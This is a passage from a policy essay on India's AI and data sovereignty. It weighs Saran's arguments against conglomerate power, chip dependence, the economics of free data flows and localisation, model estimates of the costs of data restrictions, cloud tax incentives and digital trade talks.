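The worry about conglomerates also has some support. *From Panini to the AI stack*, an opinion piece in The Sangai Express by the government minister Hardeep Singh Puri, lists the investments that companies announced at the summit. The Adani Group promised $100 billion by 2035 for AI data centres powered by renewable energy. Puri writes that India is building its capacity "with sovereign design", but his list also includes $15 billion from Google over five years and $8.3 billion from Amazon's cloud business.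 Indian companies can also have foreign shareholders, and Meta and Google both bought stakes in Reliance's Jio Platforms in 2020.

Saran can reply that he doesn't want the state to have this power either. In 2022 he asked for citizens to decide, and in 2025 he rejected "big gov". Open infrastructure also limits domestic giants, because a small company can build on UPI without asking Reliance. And Indian voters can remove their government, but not Meta's board.

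Saran's proposals answer the point about conglomerates better than the point about the state. In 2022 he treated privacy as something each country should debate, but a right that a majority may refuse to grant does little for an unpopular minority. India's Supreme Court had already recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017. Indian citizens lack a regulator and courts that hold the government to that right, and his proposals barely cover either.

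### How much control over AI is within reach

The Indian government admits how hard it would be to control AI fully. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter in its annual economic survey, says that many people can use AI but that training the most advanced models increasingly favours a small set of firms, because it takes so much capital, computing power, data and energy. Joshi reached a similar conclusion about most other nations.

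Access to chips is the most obvious weakness. An article in ThePrint describes it as "metered, licensed and priced", on terms that Washington can change with a memo. American export rules also apply to the Dutch and Taiwanese companies that chip production depends on. This kind of dependence does no harm until somebody uses it. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

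American suppliers now present themselves as a way to achieve sovereignty. At the Delhi summit the United States sought to become the "partner of choice in enabling AI sovereignty", according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Microsoft and Amazon sell "sovereign" cloud services, and in 2025 OpenAI began offering to help governments build data centres in their own countries. A country that buys such a system can keep its data inside its borders and may get a say in who sees it, but it still depends on American chips and on an American company for the next model.

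The offer is easy to make because nobody has settled what "sovereignty" means. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) reported that people at the summit could not agree on a definition, though almost everyone agreed that a few dominant companies should not control AI. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) counted 88 countries that nevertheless signed up to frameworks for "sovereign AI" that would work across borders. In December 2026, experts in New Delhi were still discussing how to define and measure AI sovereignty, according to IANS's *Experts examine how AI sovereignty should be defined and measured in India* (2026).

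The best reply on Saran's behalf is that a country needs only enough control to bargain with. An essay in a Carnegie Endowment collection (2026) recommends "strategic leverage" over a "sovereignty moonshot". India would look for bottlenecks in the supply chain, build up industries such as processor packaging and testing, and use them in negotiations. Countries that need something from India would have a reason not to cut India off.

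That plan differs from the one in ORF's summit report, which relies mostly on applications. Bhandari (2026) thinks India should ask what the world needs, not what applications it can build on someone else's infrastructure. He points out that the government's semiconductor programme has done better than its higher-profile AI programme. Bhandari seems right about leverage, because an Indian app that runs on an American model gives the United States no reason to keep supplying the model. An app built on a downloaded open-weight model is safer, since nobody can easily take the model back.

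Lokmat Times (2026) reported that Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam AI cited the India Stack as a precedent at the summit. He said much of the technology was proprietary, so Indians built their own and made it open to everybody. The precedent is weaker for frontier models because UPI needed ordinary computers and banks that had to obey their regulator, and India had both. A frontier model needs enormous numbers of advanced chips, and the Reserve Bank can't order anyone to supply them.

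Smaller countries have even less to bargain with. Yadav and colleagues suggest that middle powers such as India, Brazil and South Africa form coalitions with other developing countries. Bogantes wanted Latin American and Caribbean countries to organise as a region before seeking partners elsewhere. India would be a useful ally in such a coalition, but it also hopes to sell its own systems to the other members.

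## The case for free data flows and how far it answers Saran

Advocates of free data flows believe that a country mostly harms itself by keeping its data within its borders. They argue against data localisation, or data sovereignty in general, and their main arguments don't mention Saran. He doesn't call for localisation, so some of their best points don't apply to him.

### Why let data leave

The argument usually starts from the fact that copying data doesn't use it up, as *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) notes. That report is by the WTO and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. People also learn more from data when they combine it with other data, so Susan Aaronson argues in *Data is disruptive* (2021) that a government that hoards data reduces the benefit to the public, including its own citizens. She wrote the paper for the Hinrich Foundation, an Asian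 charity that promotes trade.

Aaronson also applies this to companies. She writes that some 25 internet companies, mainly American and Chinese, control vast amounts of data, and that the lack of transparency in data markets lets them take more data than they need and hoard it. This is close to India's complaint about access. If hoarding is the harm, letting data move freely across borders fixes only the hoarding that governments cause.

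Small countries and small firms have more to lose from restrictions on data flows. Deborah Elms (2021), in *Digital Sovereignty*, also for the Hinrich Foundation, points out that even a tiny business in a poor country may email its customers and keep its records in the cloud. India and China have the market and the engineers to run their own data centres, but a Pacific island state doesn't, and foreign companies may leave if it demands local storage. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) adds that restrictions also hurt local firms with clients abroad, especially small ones that can't keep track of every country's rules. But Africa at LSE's *Digital sovereignty is now the big goal for small states* (2025) argues that small states want sovereignty for "survival and self-determination", not protectionism. Both can be right, since the states with the best reason to want control are also the least able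 to demand it.

India's concern is that data restrictions could hurt its exports. A 2018 opinion piece in ThePrint discussed whether the outsourcing industry could survive a "data trade war". India sells more than $200 billion of software and related services abroad each year, and much of that work involves foreign customers' data. If Germany copied the Reserve Bank's payments rule and applied it to insurance, a firm in Pune that processes German claims would lose the contract. The payments rule led to complaints from trading partners, according to the Goethe-Institut, but Indian outsourcing kept growing. The danger to exports probably comes from broad restrictions that other countries imitate. The International Center for Law and Economics, an American research centre, makes the general case for free data flows in *Keeping Data Flowing Is in India's Interest*, and names China, Iran and Russia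 as the leaders of the movement to restrict data.

The last main argument is about surveillance. The piece in ThePrint called it Orwellian to present local storage as a privacy protection, because local storage gives Indian officials easier access to the data. Elms notes that Vietnam's cybersecurity law requires companies to store users' data in the country and hand it over on request. Local storage doesn't keep foreign governments out either. The Belfer Center at Harvard explains that the US CLOUD Act makes American companies answer to American law wherever their servers are. Both the Indian and US governments may therefore be able to obtain a record that an American company keeps in Mumbai.

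The India Forum's *Data Localisation* (2019) called India's policy "digital mercantilism", after the old doctrine that one country's gain in trade is another's loss. The article accepts that the Reserve Bank needs payment records to detect money laundering, but argues that India could get them through reciprocal agreements like the one under which it already shares data on Americans' accounts with the US tax authority. Burman and Sharma (2021) reached a similar view in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment that scored India's options. They ranked light restrictions combined with agreements on access first. They ranked free flow with the existing slow procedure for legal requests last, below every form of localisation, which counts against the view that India need only leave data unrestricted.

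### What the estimates measure

Most estimates of the cost of restrictions come from *computable general equilibrium* models, sets of equations that describe how industries and countries trade with one another. Economists feed in a rise in costs and calculate what happens to output. An early example for data was *The Costs of Data Localisation*, a 2014 study by Bauer and colleagues at ECIPE, a free-trade think tank in Brussels. It covered seven jurisdictions, including India, and assumed that stricter data rules lower productivity, most of all in industries that use a lot of data. It estimated India's loss at about 0.1% of GDP from rules passed or proposed by then, and at 0.8% if localisation covered the whole economy.

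Estimates like these can stay in circulation after the rules they were based on have changed. Elms cites a warning from a Vietnamese industry association that the country's 2019 cybersecurity law could cut growth by 1.7%. The ECIPE study had given the same figure for Vietnam five years earlier, based on older rules.

Elms also relies on the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund. ITIF estimated that a one-point rise on its index of data restrictions reduces a country's trade output by 7% and its productivity by 2.9% over five years. But in 2022 the OECD still found "very little empirical evidence" about how localisation affects economies and societies.

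The most quoted figure is that localisation raises the cost of hosting data by 15 to 55%. It appears in the World Bank's *Moving toward an outcome-based approach for digital sovereignty* and almost certainly comes from an online survey that the OECD and WTO ran in 2022. Eighty-five firms answered in full, of which 25 were Japanese and three-quarters were large. They guessed that having to keep a local copy would add 16% to their data management costs, and that a ban on sending the data abroad would bring the increase to about 55%.

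The survey supports weaker conclusions than the World Bank draws from it. "Data management" included equipment and legal work as well as hosting. Few small firms answered, though the World Bank says they suffer most. The researchers assigned a cost increase of 500% to any firm that said it would stop its activities. About 8% of firms said a transfer ban would keep them out of some markets. If these are the firms that were assigned the 500% increase, they account for roughly 40 of the 55 percentage points. Data management made up 11% of the average firm's expenses, so the 16% increase comes to less than 2% of total costs.

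The OECD/WTO report uses these answers in a much larger model, which includes three effects. Rules on transfers make exporting more expensive, and the researchers estimated the increase from past trade and an index of digital restrictions. Safeguards make customers trust companies and buy more. Local storage rules force firms to buy more data services at home.

| If every country… | Change in world GDP |
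|---|---|
| dropped its rules on data transfers | −0.91% |
| allowed transfers with safeguards | +1.77% |
| required case-by-case permission for all transfers | −4.53% |
| dropped its localisation rules | +0.18% |
| required a local copy but let data leave | +0.04% |
| banned transfers in finance, telecoms and IT services | −0.56% |
| required local storage and banned transfers in every sector | −4.63% |

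In the model, dropping the rules would raise world GDP by 1.28% through cheaper trade, but the loss of trust would turn that gain into a loss. The model therefore doesn't support unregulated flow, although people often cite the 4.5% loss as if it did. The size of the trust effect depends on 85 firms' guesses about their own sales, so the case for safeguards over no rules at all is weaker than the precise figures make it look.

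India is also a long way from the extreme scenarios, because its firm storage rules cover only particular sectors. Tech Policy Press lists insurance records since 2015, payments since 2018 and firms under the securities regulator since 2023. The closest scenario is the ban in finance, telecoms and IT services, which would cause a world loss of about half a percent if every country adopted one. Localisation rules are common. Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez Gonzalez, in *The Nature, Evolution and Potential Implications of Data Localisation Measures*, counted 100 measures in 40 countries by early 2023, and more than two-thirds of them combined local storage with a ban on transfers.

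In the model, if every country moved to open transfers with safeguards, GDP would rise by about 5% in low-income countries and 4.3% in lower-middle-income ones, the group that includes India, but by only 0.5% in rich ones. That result challenges anyone who defends restrictions on behalf of the Global South.

But GDP counts everything produced inside a country, including profits that belong to foreign owners, so the model can't measure value capture. As the report acknowledges, the model also leaves out economies of scale and network effects, because no available trade model includes them. UNCTAD uses those two mechanisms to explain why the biggest data companies keep growing. The model's estimate of the cost of restrictions may therefore be right, but it does little to address the complaint behind them.

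### A smaller total and a larger share

Suppose apps using Indian data earn 100 billion rupees a year, and 20 billion of it stays in India as wages, profits and taxes. A localisation law then raises costs, and total earnings fall to 90 billion. If the law also helps Indian companies win business, so that 30% now stays in India, the country gets 27 billion. That is 7 billion more than before, even though total earnings have fallen by 10 billion.

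If India's share rises only to 22%, it gets 19.8 billion and is slightly poorer than before. India may also lose in the first case if another country retaliates and Indian outsourcing firms lose more than 7 billion in contracts. In a small country, the foreign company may leave altogether, leaving nothing to share.

Elms accepts that the favourable outcome is possible for big markets. She expects domestic firms in India and China to gain market share from such policies, which she considers protectionism. Burman and Sharma report that Indian advocates expect more innovation and a larger "producer surplus", meaning what producers earn above their costs, but doubt that localisation always delivers it. Even if it does, the extra income could be shared unevenly within the country, going to a conglomerate with its own data centres while a small shop that rents foreign servers pays more.

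### Does the income stay where the data stays?

The example depends on the assumption that localisation raises India's share, and so does the whole economic case for localisation. In July 2021 the Reserve Bank barred Mastercard from issuing new cards because the company had not stored its payment data in India. Mastercard moved the data and the bank lifted the ban. India got the records and showed that a country with a large market can make a foreign company obey, but Mastercard remained an American company that earns fees on Indian cards.

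India's February 2026 budget separates data from income even more clearly. Vinod Rai's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* reports that India offered a tax holiday until 2047 to foreign companies that provide cloud services to the world from Indian data centres. The holiday covers sales to customers abroad. Foreign companies must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, which pays tax as usual. If the data centre belongs to the same group as the foreign company, the tax office will accept a profit of 15% on the centre's costs.

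Suppose an American company earns $100 from a German bank for computing done in Chennai, and its Indian subsidiary spends $50 running the servers. India can tax the subsidiary on a profit of $7.50. Some of the $50 pays Indian wages and electricity bills, but a good part goes on imported chips. The remaining $42.50, less the company's other costs, belongs to the parent, and India won't tax it for two decades. This may still be a sensible bargain, because without the tax holiday the company might have built in Malaysia and India would have got nothing. But the government is competing for servers by giving up tax on much of the income they generate.

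Indian ownership somewhat changes who gains. Rai reports that Reliance plans to invest $110 billion over seven years, and that Tata's consultancy arm will build data centre capacity for OpenAI, starting at 100 megawatts. Tata earns money from the buildings, but OpenAI keeps the model and the customers and sets the prices.

Several writers therefore think that control of systems matters more than where data is stored. Digital Watch's *Digital sovereignty in Asia moves beyond US versus non-US cloud debate* separates control over data from technical and operational control. In practice, a government would want to know who holds the encryption keys, who can change the software and who can switch the service off. The World Bank likewise says that localisation doesn't make companies accountable without good rules and a regulator able to enforce them.

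Storing data at home therefore does little to keep the income it generates in the country unless local firms own the service or can use the data. It does much more to give regulators access to records, so the economic argument for localisation is weaker than the regulatory one.

### Digital trade talks in 2025 and 2026

A tax captures the income more directly. From 2016 India charged a 6% "equalisation levy" on payments to foreign companies for online advertising. When an Indian shop bought 100 rupees of advertising from Google, the treasury received 6 rupees, although the shop may have paid them through higher prices. India abolished the levy from April 2025, weeks after Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries that tax American technology firms. India thus gave up, under trade pressure, its most direct way to capture value, but kept its storage rules.

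The Atlantic Council (2022) listed what divided India and the United States on data, including India's push for localisation, its concern about digital colonialism and America's lack of strong privacy law. The two countries have since moved closer in some ways. India has adopted its permissive 2023 Act, and the United States has become less consistent in its support for free data flows. In October 2023 it withdrew its support at the WTO for binding rules on such flows, and since April 2025 it has limited bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China and a few other countries. Aaronson had observed in 2021 that Washington increasingly treated control of data as a matter of national security.

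India has still avoided binding itself to free data flows. Its trade agreement with Britain, signed in July 2025, has a chapter on digital trade but no firm promise to allow them. In February 2026 India and the United States announced a framework for an interim trade deal and said they would work towards rules on digital trade. Such rules could prevent India from localising more data later, an option its government has carefully preserved.

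### Which criticisms reach Saran

Saran and the economists who favour free flow disagree less about transfers than their language suggests. He admires the GDPR, and the OECD/WTO scenario with the best results includes similar European rules among its "safeguards". ITIF (2021) also supports strong privacy laws and accepts that companies should be responsible for what happens to data they send abroad. The cost of strict localisation is an argument against Ambani's 2019 position and any wide use of India's new powers, but hardly against Saran's position.

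Strict privacy law can help big tech, which is a more damaging point for Saran. Elms cites research that found Google gained market share in web analytics and advertising after the GDPR took effect, because it could adapt faster than smaller rivals. The law may have made the industry answer to voters, as Saran wants, but also left it more concentrated, a trade-off he doesn't discuss.

Saran's wish for each country to hold its own debate about privacy and data also has a drawback. Elms points out that while the GDPR was the only strict law, companies could cope by applying it everywhere. Twenty different strict laws are much harder for a small exporter to follow. If democracies made rules together, as Saran urges, that would reduce the problem, but governments never set up the bodies he backed.

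The "prudent balance" he and Sarma want would do little to restrain a government, because a minister could use the powers in India's draft rules of 2025 and still claim to have struck that balance. In *Cross-Border Data Transfers and Data Localization Mandate under the Data Protection Regime*, Malviya and Singh (2025) criticise those rules for letting the government keep data in India regardless of how safe the destination is.

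Reciprocity is harder to judge. If India withholds its farm maps until Brazil publishes its own, Aaronson's argument implies that both countries lose in the meantime, since India would give up nothing by sharing first. But a country that has already shared all its data has nothing left to offer in exchange, and India's threat to withhold its maps may persuade Brazil to publish.

The estimates measure output and exports, so they don't address Saran's main complaint, which is about who makes the rules for public debate. Someone could accept every figure and still agree with him about whether an Indian court should be able to overrule a platform in California.
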